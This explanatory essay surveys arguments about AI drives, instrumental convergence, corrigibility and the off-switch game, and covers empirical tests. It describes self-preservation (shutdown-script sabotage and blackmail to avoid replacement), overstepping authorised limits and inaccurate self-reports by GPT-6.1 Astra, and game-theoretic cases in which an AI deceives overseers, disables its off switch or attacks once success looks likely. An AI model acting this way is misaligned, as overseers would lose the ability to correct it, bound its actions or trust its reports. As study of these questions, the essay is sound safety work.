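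He did not think of such machines as enemies. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to critics from the same year, he regretted using the word "outsmart" in the title of an earlier article, because one critic thought it implied that machines would plot against people. In the paperclip paper, he still concluded that building superintelligence with great care, as soon as possible, seemed to minimise the overall risk, since it could protect people from other dangers such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

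The best-known summary of the danger comes from a book chapter that Yudkowsky drafted in August 2006 and published in 2008. The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He imagined that an AI might develop nanotechnology capable of rearranging matter on a large scale about a week after it could predict how proteins fold, though he presented this only as a scenario he had thought of. Programs have predicted the shapes of most proteins well since about 2020. No such nanotechnology has followed, but those programs were not designed to develop it.

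### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008) generalized the argument in "The Basic AI Drives". He used "drive" to mean a tendency that a sufficiently advanced AI will have, whatever its goal, unless its designers counteract it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, his example was a chess-playing robot. Unless its makers were very careful, he said, it would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, steal resources and behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He meant this to apply to any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it uses neural networks or theorem provers.

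The robot would first want to improve itself. A better algorithm helps in every future game, so even a small improvement is worth a lot. If the designers blocked access to its code, the robot would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. It could build a second program to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and change only that. Since a careless change could damage everything it does afterwards, it would also want to understand itself thoroughly before changing anything.

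Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would try to be rational, in the economist's sense of having consistent preferences. He gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, without ending up better off by his own standards. Markets and evolution put pressure only on the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, but a self-improving AI would look for every possible weakness and remove those that were easy enough to fix. It would end up ranking outcomes by a single utility function and choosing the actions with the highest expected utility.

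It would then protect that function. If a malicious arsonist persuaded an AI that loves books to want to burn them, the AI would spend its future working against its present goal. Omohundro allowed three exceptions:

- An AI might have a peculiar goal that refers to its own utility function, such as wanting the stored function to have the value zero.
- Storing the function might take up so much memory that the AI would delete parts it never expected to use.
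- An AI might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show it to others, so that they would believe its threats.

The last exception came from Carl Shulman, a researcher who later wrote about the limits of the drives. An AI may have a good reason to change its goals when others can see them.

If the robot's goal is to win actual games, it would also protect the way it measures success, because a false count of its wins would be useless to it. If its goal were only to maximize the stored count, it would be open to Yudkowsky's "wirehead" failure. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the outside world. That is much harder than it sounds when the system is trained, because it learns from a score.

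Self-protection is the simplest to explain. A chess-playing robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so shutdown is a terrible outcome given its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could understand this and explain it to his friends, but that adults at Omohundro's lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

Finally, the robot would want space, time, matter and energy, and would want to use them efficiently. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that most goals require resources and that having more usually makes better outcomes possible. The words "most" and "usually" matter because the argument that these drives would lead an AI to destroy people depends on how many goals the drives apply to.

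### Instrumental convergence

In 2012 Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. By itself, this doesn't imply that they would harm anyone. The full argument has roughly these steps.

1. The AI chooses actions in the outside world by how well it expects them to serve its final goal.
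2. For most final goals, staying in operation and having more resources make success likelier or greater.
3. The AI's goal has no limit beyond which more would be useless.
4. People use resources that the AI could use, or might switch it off.
5. The AI's goal gives people too little weight to outweigh what it would gain by removing them.
6. The AI can remove them at little cost or risk to itself.
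7. So it removes them.

The orthogonality thesis makes the fifth step possible because it allows a superintelligence to have a goal that places no value on people. The argument does not assume that the AI hates them.

The science writer and sceptic Michael Shermer (2017) objected that all these doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of ifs. This is true of the list above, and the conclusion can't be more likely than the weakest step. But a long argument can still be good if each step is likely given the ones before it, so the objection only matters if some steps are doubtful.

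### Counting the options

The claim about most goals is the only part of the argument that researchers have proved in a mathematical form. Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one end state, or stay on, in which case it can choose among three others. Its goal gives each end state a value. If nothing is known about the goal, one can treat the four values as independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state then has the same chance of being the best, so

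P(the best end state requires staying on) = 3/4

With 999 end states to choose from instead of three, the chance would be 999 in 1,000.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They showed that the values don't have to be random. Any four different values can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The switched-off state gets the highest value in 6 of these, and one of the other three states gets it in the remaining 18, so most rearrangements of any such goal favour staying on. They measured power, roughly, by how well an agent could do from a given position on average across possible goals. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for the AI that is off and 3/4 for the AI that can pick the best of three.

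The theorems assume an agent that always makes the best possible choice and has complete knowledge of a world with a finite number of states. Some also assume that the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. They count possible goals but don't show which ones training would produce. Turner later warned against treating the theorems as a forecast about trained systems.

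The advantage in the example also depends on the AI being able to choose later. If chance picked among the three remaining states, the AI would compare the value of shutdown with their average value. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would prefer shutdown half the time.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list of convergent means. He found that, even if an agent's desires are random, rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, that keep the agent's desires the same, or that give the agent more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other means on the list, such as self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concluded that the tendencies he did find give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

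Gallow's result is a serious problem for arguments that assume complete ignorance about an AI's goal. If the goal can be anything, such as keeping a particular pebble in place, there is no reason to expect more steel or electricity to help achieve it. A goal of making paperclips is different because it requires matter and energy. The argument therefore depends on which goals AIs will actually have, which the theorems don't establish.

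Developers train models on human writing and human approval, which should bring a model's aims, if it has any, much closer to human ones than a random draw would. This is the best objection to a probability such as 3/4. It works less well against Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot has an ordinary goal that its makers chose. Developers increasingly reward models for completing long tasks, and an AI with the goal of completing a task would fail if it were switched off halfway.

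### Narrow and limited goals

Another objection is that a chess program could never try to stop anyone from unplugging it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that such a program's goal has meaning only within the positions and moves that people defined for it. The program searches through legal chess moves, and guarding a power cable is not one of them, so the search would never include it, however much computing power the program had.

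This objection is correct about chess programs, and Omohundro invited it by using a chess robot as his example. To resist being unplugged, the robot would need a model of the world that includes its own plug, and actions that can affect the plug. A language model that runs commands on a computer has something like both. It can read and edit a file that describes how the computer will shut it down.

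An AI might also have a goal that requires few resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible. Neither would be much use, so designers would more likely try to put a limit on a useful goal.

Limiting the amount an AI wants may not be enough. Suppose the AI only wants 1,000 paperclips, with a value of 1 if it has them and 0 otherwise. Once it has made them, it may be 99.9% sure it counted correctly. Further checks could raise this to 99.99%, so it has a reason to build more sensors, and then a reason to protect them. As in the Riemann hypothesis example, a tiny improvement justifies an enormous effort if the AI gives up nothing it values. A goal that also penalized effort would remove much of this incentive.

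A limit on time works better. Suppose an AI gets a value of 1 for each hour in which it works, but each later hour counts for only a fraction γ of the hour before. All the hours after the present one are then worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.5, the whole future is worth as much as the current hour, and the AI would give up at most one hour's work to prevent its shutdown. If γ is 0.99, the future is worth 99 hours' work. An AI that cares only about the next few minutes therefore has little reason to scheme for its survival or to gather resources that would take a year to pay off. But businesses want AIs for projects that last weeks or months, and an AI with no interest in next week would do these badly unless something else kept it working toward the project's goal.

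### Whether people would be in the way

Others after Brown also expected a superintelligence to lose interest in the Earth. One reader of a 2016 blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that very intelligent AIs would mostly be interested in one another. Schmidhuber pointed out that people are much more intelligent than ants but kill only the few that invade their homes. Another reader answered that people haven't wiped out the ants because ants do useful ecological work. A superintelligence might not need anything from people, and they might be the only threat to it on Earth.

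Schmidhuber's comparison with ants is less comforting than he intended. People who want a car park will pour concrete over an ants' nest without a thought, even though they do not hunt ants down. Ants have survived because people have never wanted to use every piece of land.

*But why would the AI kill us* argues that an AI with no concern for living things would have a use for all of them. The biosphere contains a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and each other. That energy would be a modest supply for a machine that could build around the Sun, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that cared about people even slightly could leave them their sunlight and lose almost nothing, but one that did not care at all would have no reason to give up even that much. It would also probably need the Earth's matter before it could reach anything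 larger.

Bostrom's words "however slightly" imply that a slight benefit is enough for an AI to destroy people if it places no value on them. By the same reasoning, if the benefit is small, the AI may spare people if it cares about them even slightly. It might still remove their ability to switch it off.

### When it pays to cooperate

All of this assumes that the AI can get rid of people without much risk. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs that might be able to defeat humanity but could not be confident of succeeding. He argued that the drives are less threatening in such AIs because they are less likely to succeed and have less reason to try.

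His comparison can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *W* the value to the AI of winning, *L* the value of losing and *C* the value of cooperating with people. It does better to attack only if

*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose, using invented figures, that winning a conflict is worth 100 to an AI (*W*) and losing is worth 0 (*L*). An AI with modest goals might get 90 from cooperation, because people can easily give it most of what it wants, so it should attack only if its chance of success is above 90%. A paperclip maximiser might get only 1 from cooperation, because people will never let it have the whole Earth, so it should attack if its chance is above 1%. Two AIs with the same drive to acquire resources can therefore behave very differently.

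Shulman therefore suggested that if nobody can make reliably safe AIs, people might still reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy. They could also make a credible commitment, such as promising a threatening AI a generous share of future wealth, to narrow the gap between what it would gain by cooperating and what it would gain by winning.

The AI has to be able to believe the promise, and people have little practice in making binding promises to machines. Also, if an AI expects to become more capable, it may do best to cooperate now and attack later, when *p* is higher. Its good behaviour in the meantime would show only that it was not yet confident of winning. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest for AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity and expect to stay that way. It gives little reason to expect safety from the much more powerful machine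 that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Caplan's reply to Yudkowsky

Schmidhuber's ants came up under an exchange that began when Yudkowsky listed four claims and asked Caplan which of them he denied. The claims were the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, the possibility that AIs gain in capability very rapidly or become far more capable than people, and the conclusion that unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem. In Yudkowsky's strong version of instrumental convergence, a paperclip maximiser would want to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, hide its real thoughts from them, and give no sign of its aims until it was nearly certain of victory.

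Caplan agreed with this, and he also accepted that AIs are not automatically nice. He rejected the claim about rapid gains, at least in spirit, and thought Hanson had won his debate with Yudkowsky about it. He also denied that the conclusion followed. He wrote that no creature or species is automatically nice, and humanity certainly isn't, so the lack of automatic niceness seemed a flimsy reason to worry about AIs. Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and this scared him no more than un-nice governments already did.

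Caplan was right that "not automatically nice" is too weak a claim on its own. But a reader called John noticed that Caplan had already accepted a stronger one, instrumental convergence. If it is true, programmers could make a dangerous AI by accident if they gave it an open-ended goal that leaves people out, even with no wicked government involved. Caplan's only remaining objection was that no AI would become powerful enough quickly enough, so Good's intelligence explosion argument matters much more to his disagreement with Yudkowsky than the paperclip example does.

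Another reader gave each of Yudkowsky's four claims a 50% chance, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. Multiplying the chances this way assumes the claims are independent, but the last is supposed to follow from the other three. Most people would also think a 6% chance of the world ending is worth worrying about.

### Models that resist shutdown

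For years, writers could only argue about whether a machine would try to avoid being switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested this by giving language models a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer and warning them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

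Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models might simply be confused, since the instructions asked them both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that made this impossible. When they reran the test with a clear statement that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade later reported that several newer models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to. Small changes in wording greatly affected how often this happened, and Palisade found rates as high as 97% in some versions of the test.

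Confusion about priorities and an instrumental drive are compatible explanations. Omohundro's robot has no survival instinct either. It resists shutdown because it has a task to finish, and it would have no reason to resist if its goal ranked obeying the shutdown above finishing. Omohundro said that the drives appear only where nothing counteracts them, and the DeepMind result suggests that developers can counteract the tendency in these models with a clear instruction. But someone has to remember to give the instruction, and according to Palisade's results, it does not always work.

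Palisade also found that the models resisted more often when told they would never run again, which fits his account less well. If a model's only goal were to finish the problems in front of it, this would give it no more reason to resist, because it would leave the same problems unfinished either way. The extra resistance may come from stories and other writing in which machines fear death as people do. Similarly, the hostile answers of models trained on bad advice seem to come from stories about villains.

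Also in 2025, Anthropic put models in charge of e-mail at an invented company. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Critics also suspected that the models recognised the set-up of a thriller and continued the plot. There is some evidence against this explanation. In a version where Claude had to state whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. But what a model writes about its situation may not reflect why it acts.

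These experiments support the claim about survival better than the claim about resources. Editing one script to finish a set of mathematics problems is very different from trying to take the Earth's atoms. The break-in at Hugging Face came a little closer to Omohundro's prediction about resources, since the agents entered other people's machines as a means to an end, but they were apparently after information, not more computers to run on.

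## Whether a rational AI would defer to its makers or to another AI

Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because its goal gives no weight to its makers' wishes. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky thought that an AI would defer to its makers, at least while it was young, if it wanted the same thing as they did and knew that they may have made mistakes in building it. An AI defers when it acts on another party's judgement instead of its own, either because that judgement seems more reliable or because the AI's design requires it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would defer because it had good reason to.

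### Unity of will

He thought a safeguard would work on an AI that rewrites itself only if the AI agreed to it. Such an AI would treat each line of its code as evidence that some programmer once thought the line was a good idea. If a programmer wrote a craving for ice cream into the code, the AI would keep the craving only if a typed message recommending it would have been just as persuasive.

Yudkowsky argued that people find this consent hard to imagine because they expect everyone to favour themselves. If John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe", she hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. But two people judging whether a third person is trustworthy can expect to reach roughly the same answer. Yudkowsky thought that an AI without a self-favouring bias would judge itself as if it were somebody else. It could then agree with its programmers even about limits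 on its own power. He called this agreement "unity of will".

1. The AI and its makers share a final goal.
2. The AI has no bias towards itself, so it judges itself as it would judge any similar AI.
3. The makers are better than a new AI at judging how likely a new AI is to go wrong.
4. So the AI should accept their estimate of how reliable some other new AI is.
5. The AI is itself a new AI, so it should accept their estimate of its own reliability too.
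6. Any disagreements that remain will shrink as evidence comes in, so few of them are worth a fight now.
7. So the AI accepts the safeguards its makers propose.

The AI may accept a safeguard even if it thinks it probably doesn't need one. Suppose a safeguard reduces the benefit to people by 1 unit if the AI is sound and prevents a loss of 1,000 units if the AI has gone wrong. The AI should want the safeguard if the chance that it has gone wrong is above about 1 in 1,000. An AI that valued power only as a means of helping people would not object, unlike one that valued power for its own sake.

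Yudkowsky's main example was a rule against hiding anything from the programmers. They keep the AI friendly by observing it, comparing its idea of friendliness with their own better one, and correcting the difference. An AI that wants to be friendly depends on this process, so it has a reason to stay open to inspection and to help the programmers build what he called a "poor man's flight recorder", a readable log of its thoughts in storage that it cannot alter. If a later version of the AI decided to hide something, the log would record the decision before the AI could act on it.

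### When the programmers are wrong

Yudkowsky conceded that a programmer with a badly mistaken idea of friendliness could use the same process to make the AI worse, and that the friendly thing for the AI to do would then be to hide its thoughts. He added in a note that the programmers' reaction if they found out might make hiding them a bad idea overall, but that the benefits would still be real.

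He answered that the AI should imagine knowing only that its future self has decided to hide something from its programmers. Either the programmers are wrong or the AI has gone wrong, and he thought the second was both more likely and more disastrous. As an invented example, suppose that out of 1,000 AIs, 50 go wrong and decide to hide it, while 5 sound ones rightly decide to hide something from programmers who are about to make a terrible mistake. Of the 55 AIs that decide to hide something, 50 are faulty. An AI that doesn't yet know which group it will join should therefore want a safeguard that stops all 55 and that its future self cannot switch off, because a faulty AI would feel as justified as a sound one.

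This reasoning is persuasive as long as the AI accepts the safeguard in advance. Later, when the AI has particular reasons to think the programmers are wrong, it knows more than that it wants to hide something, and it may decide that the general odds don't apply to it. Yudkowsky's answer was to put the safeguard out of the AI's reach beforehand. But the AI still has to be sound when it agrees, and he acknowledged that an AI that had already departed from friendliness probably wouldn't care about the rule. The argument therefore offers only a way to preserve a goal that is already good.

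The premise about bias requires more than unselfishness. An AI with no wish to favour itself could still be overconfident, for example because its training rewarded confident answers. It may also know things about itself that it doesn't know about another AI. If it has just checked a calculation four times, it has a legitimate reason to trust that calculation more than its makers do.

Yudkowsky insisted that the makers must really be better judges than the AI, since it would otherwise be deferring for a false reason. He thought they were better judges than a young AI, which would have little common sense. He said a young AI should complain as much as possible about a human decision that looks catastrophic but then follow it, and a mature AI could later correct any mistake that was not permanent. He found it hard to think of a catastrophic error that an AI would spot and people would go on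 ignoring, unless the people were malicious. This was too optimistic, because people with good intentions also ignore warnings when they are in a hurry or have already heard many false ones.

In his example of a disagreement that shrinks, the AI thinks the sky is sea-green, the programmers think it is turquoise, and better measurements bring their views closer. A dispute about what is good for people will shrink this way only if evidence can settle it, and whether it can is the old question of moral convergence.

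### When rational agents must agree

In "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to a claim if two conditions hold. The first is that they started with the same probabilities and changed them only in response to evidence, as the rules of probability require. The second is that their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have seen different evidence and have not described it to each other.

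For example, an AI and a programmer both start by giving a software change an even chance of being safe. The AI's tests make it 80% sure that the change is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. The programmer has seen different evidence, which leaves her thinking there is only a 10% chance that it is safe, or odds of 1 to 9. If the two sets of evidence are related only through the safety of the change itself, and each trusts the other's reasoning, they can combine their odds:

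4/1 × 1/9 = 4/9

The AI and the programmer now both think there is about a 31% chance that the change is safe. Each has used the other's estimate as evidence rather than deferring to it. The AI should adopt the programmer's 10% only if she had already taken its tests into account. So the theorem gives a rational AI a reason to listen to its makers, but whether it should simply accept their view depends on what evidence each has seen.

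The theorem also gives no reason for people with different starting probabilities, or priors, to agree. In "Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes" (2006), Hanson argued that rational people can have different priors only if they disagree about where those priors came from, with each believing that their own are better connected to the truth. Suppose an AI starts out 90% sure that a kind of change is safe only because a programmer typed 0.9 when she meant 0.09. Once the AI learns this, it has no good reason to keep the higher figure. Hanson's argument supports Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should treat its code only as evidence of what a programmer thought, but it also applies to the programmers, whose own priors came from evolution and upbringing.

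Hanson's result assumes that an agent's priors are consistent with what it would have believed before it knew which priors it would get. A faulty AI might not satisfy this condition. It could know exactly how the typing error happened and still use 0.9.

### Shared and opposed goals

Two AIs that share a goal have no reason to mislead each other, so they can exchange estimates much as the AI and the programmer did. They still need different evidence to learn anything from the exchange. If two copies of one model read the same test results and each reports odds of 4 to 1, the combined odds are still 4 to 1, and multiplying them to get 16 to 1 would be a mistake. Copies also share any faults from their training, so one copy's approval of another is much weaker evidence than an independent check.

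Suppose that one AI wants to make paperclips and the other wants to preserve a particular mountain. If they agree that there is a 70% chance that the mountain contains iron, they may come into conflict over whether to mine it. They may also fail to agree, because the second AI would gain if the first thought the mountain was worthless, so the first has little reason to believe the second's estimate. Aumann's theorem does not apply to these AIs, because what they announce may not be what they believe.

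An AI can defer to someone about facts but not about aims. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an AI that learns its programmers meant to give it a different goal. The AI can fully accept this and still resist correction, as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would, so better evidence and more honest discussion would make no difference.

Yudkowsky tried to get around this in 2001 with "probabilistic supergoals", final goals that the AI regards as uncertain. The AI would treat what programmers told it about friendliness as evidence of what friendliness is, so what it should aim for would become a question of fact. Later proposals that rely on uncertainty about goals also treat the AI's aims this way, and they work only if the AI uses the right evidence to answer the question.

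### Corrigibility

Yudkowsky also co-wrote *Corrigibility*, which takes a less hopeful view of consent. Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps with outside correction. It must at least let its programmers change it or switch it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new AIs it builds.

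"Corrigibility" studies a simple case in which an AI has a shutdown button. The obvious design gives the AI one goal until someone presses the button, and then a second goal of shutting down. It is hard to decide how much the second goal should be worth.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. The AI can give up 1 unit of that value to deceive the programmers, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or to alarm them, which raises it to 90%. The table shows the expected value of each choice to the AI.

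| Value of shutting down after a press | Do neither | Deceive programmers | Alarm programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If an AI values shutdown too little compared with its ordinary goal, it deceives people to prevent shutdown. If it values shutdown too much, it tries to get shut down, and Soares and colleagues note that it might deliberately cause harm so that somebody presses the button. If it values the two equally, it has no reason to manipulate the programmers. But an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. The researchers found no design that met all their requirements.

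They also rejected penalising deception, because an AI that would still gain by misleading its programmers would look for ways to do so that the penalty did not cover. They compared such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted instead an AI that had no reason to deceive anybody.

Early writers on AI risk also did not think that uncertainty about its goal would be enough to make an AI defer to its makers. Suppose that programmers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to stop any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. Even if the AI were uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and tried to find out, it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

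### The off-switch game

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful about uncertainty. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) described a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If she always makes the right choice for herself, the robot can never expect to do worse by asking, because she will allow the action if it is good for her and switch the robot off if it is bad.

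The robot defers to the person because her choice is evidence about whether its plan is good. It has no reason to protect itself from her, though it would protect itself from lightning, which strikes whether or not the plan is good.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If the robot acts without asking, it can expect

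0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

Now let the person make the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She approves a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.1 × *e* × (−20) = 9 − 11*e*

Deferring is better than acting, which is worth 7, only if the person's error rate *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the chance that the action is bad falls from 0.1 to 0.01, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot should defer only to someone who errs less than about 2% of the time. The threshold falls because the robot is more confident that the action is good, even though the person is no worse at deciding.

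Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The same reasoning becomes alarming when a machine wrongly treats its makers as equally poor judges. In the extreme case, a robot that is certain its action is good will not defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the person communicates her preferences to the robot. If she is less than fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

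Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than its evidence justifies, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

Whether the robot should defer also depends on which kind of mistake the person makes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a general formula in which the person can misjudge good and bad actions at different rates. In the first example, deferring to a careless person who approves everything is worth 7, the same as acting without her, so the robot loses nothing by asking. Deferring to an overcautious person who stops every bad action but also a quarter of the good ones is worth only 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, so the robot would bypass her.

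### Listening without obeying

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Neth (2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for a woman, Alice, or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. He does better to book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will mislead him because she misspeaks, lies or is wrong about what she wants.

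Neth uses the example to separate deferring from learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared the robot's reason for deferring to a theorem Good published in 1967. It shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximises expected value never expects to lose by getting free information before it decides. But Rob could learn Alice's answer and still ignore it, and he gives up that option if he defers to her.

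The robot with the +10 and −20 action is in the same position. If the person makes mistakes 30% of the time and says no, there is still a 79% chance that the action is good, and it is worth about +3.8 on average, so a robot free to ignore her would go ahead. At an error rate of 10%, a "no" leaves an even chance that the action is good, and the robot would stop because the possible loss is twice the possible gain. At the limit of 0.18, a "no" makes the action worth exactly zero on average. At lower error rates, the robot would obey her even if it didn't have to, so the off switch adds nothing to her advice. The switch would matter only at higher error rates, where the robot has a reason to disable it.

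Good's theorem also has conditions that a real AI may not meet. Neth notes that an AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn something, because the evidence could mislead it. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly, but a sensible AI would allow for some chance of a fault, and exact updating can require more computation than is practical.

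Neth's most important objection is that the robot's prior may be as hard to specify as human preferences. Once people can make mistakes, whether the robot defers depends on that prior. The game had seemed attractive because nobody had to write down exactly what people want. A robot with a strange prior could be confident that people would accept a permanently orange sky to stop climate change, and it would not ask them first. Carey (2017) makes a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, using examples in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

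### Deference that runs out

Even a robot with a well-chosen prior may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that thinks any of three goals could be right and that people know which one is. It starts to pursue the first goal and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that the first goal is wrong but cannot tell which of the other two is right. If no compromise serves both remaining goals well, the AI does better to shut down and let people pursue the right one.

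But the AI could instead avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal better than they could. An AI that expects to learn this later has a reason to resist shutdown now. In the off-switch example, a robot that could find out for certain whether the action was good would expect 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 9 − 11*e* for any error rate above zero. The robot described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues learns about the goal only from the person at the switch. They noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

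Some compromises between possible goals also remove the AI's reason to defer. If the AI thinks the right goal is either paperclips or staples, it can fill half the universe with each. Arbital points out that this would probably serve the average of the two goals better than anything people would do.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as part of a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The institute was trying to persuade the Berkeley group that the group's approach would not work.

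Defenders of the approach can answer that an AI that has learned what people really want is right to stop deferring, because switching it off would be bad for them. This is a good answer if the AI's prior gave some weight to their actual values and its learning method would eventually find them. Yudkowsky had wanted something similar in 2001, when he expected a mature AI to correct its programmers' mistakes. But people want an off switch largely in case they have got the prior or the learning method wrong, and an AI with either flaw would be just as confident. Uncertainty could still be useful for a while, because an AI with much left to learn from people has a reason to keep listening to them, and they could use that time to find and correct its mistakes.

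### Staying within what people authorised

People now give AI models long tasks with limits on what they may do, so developers can check whether a model stops at a limit or asks before crossing it.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

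Inaccurate reports from an AI are especially damaging to the case for deferring to its overseer. In the off-switch game, the person's error rate is fixed, but a real overseer relies partly on the model's reports on its own work. If those reports are false, she will make more mistakes, and her judgement will deserve less trust. False reports also defeat the process of observation and correction that Yudkowsky's rule against hiding things was meant to protect.

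Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Some obstacles are accidental, such as a program that crashes, but others, such as a missing permission, are there because somebody wants the model to stop. Training that rewards a model for getting past accidental obstacles may also teach it to get past deliberate ones. This is a simpler explanation for the overreach than that the model had deliberately judged its users to be unreliable.

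The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber operations before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports how often models completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none, but it had a smaller set of tests. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra went on attacking simulated targets after the instructions explicitly said that anything not listed was out of bounds.

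Sometimes the model concluded that an action was outside its scope but took it anyway, arguing that it was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. Clearer wording might not have helped in these cases, because the model had already understood the limit. A robot in the off-switch game would also act without asking if it thought an action was almost certainly harmless. But the resemblance may be superficial, because here, as in the blackmail tests, the model's written reasons may not explain what it did.

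These are rates of completed attacks, so the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could reflect greater skill in the newer model rather than a greater tendency to break the rules. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it detected that it was in a simulation. The institute still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

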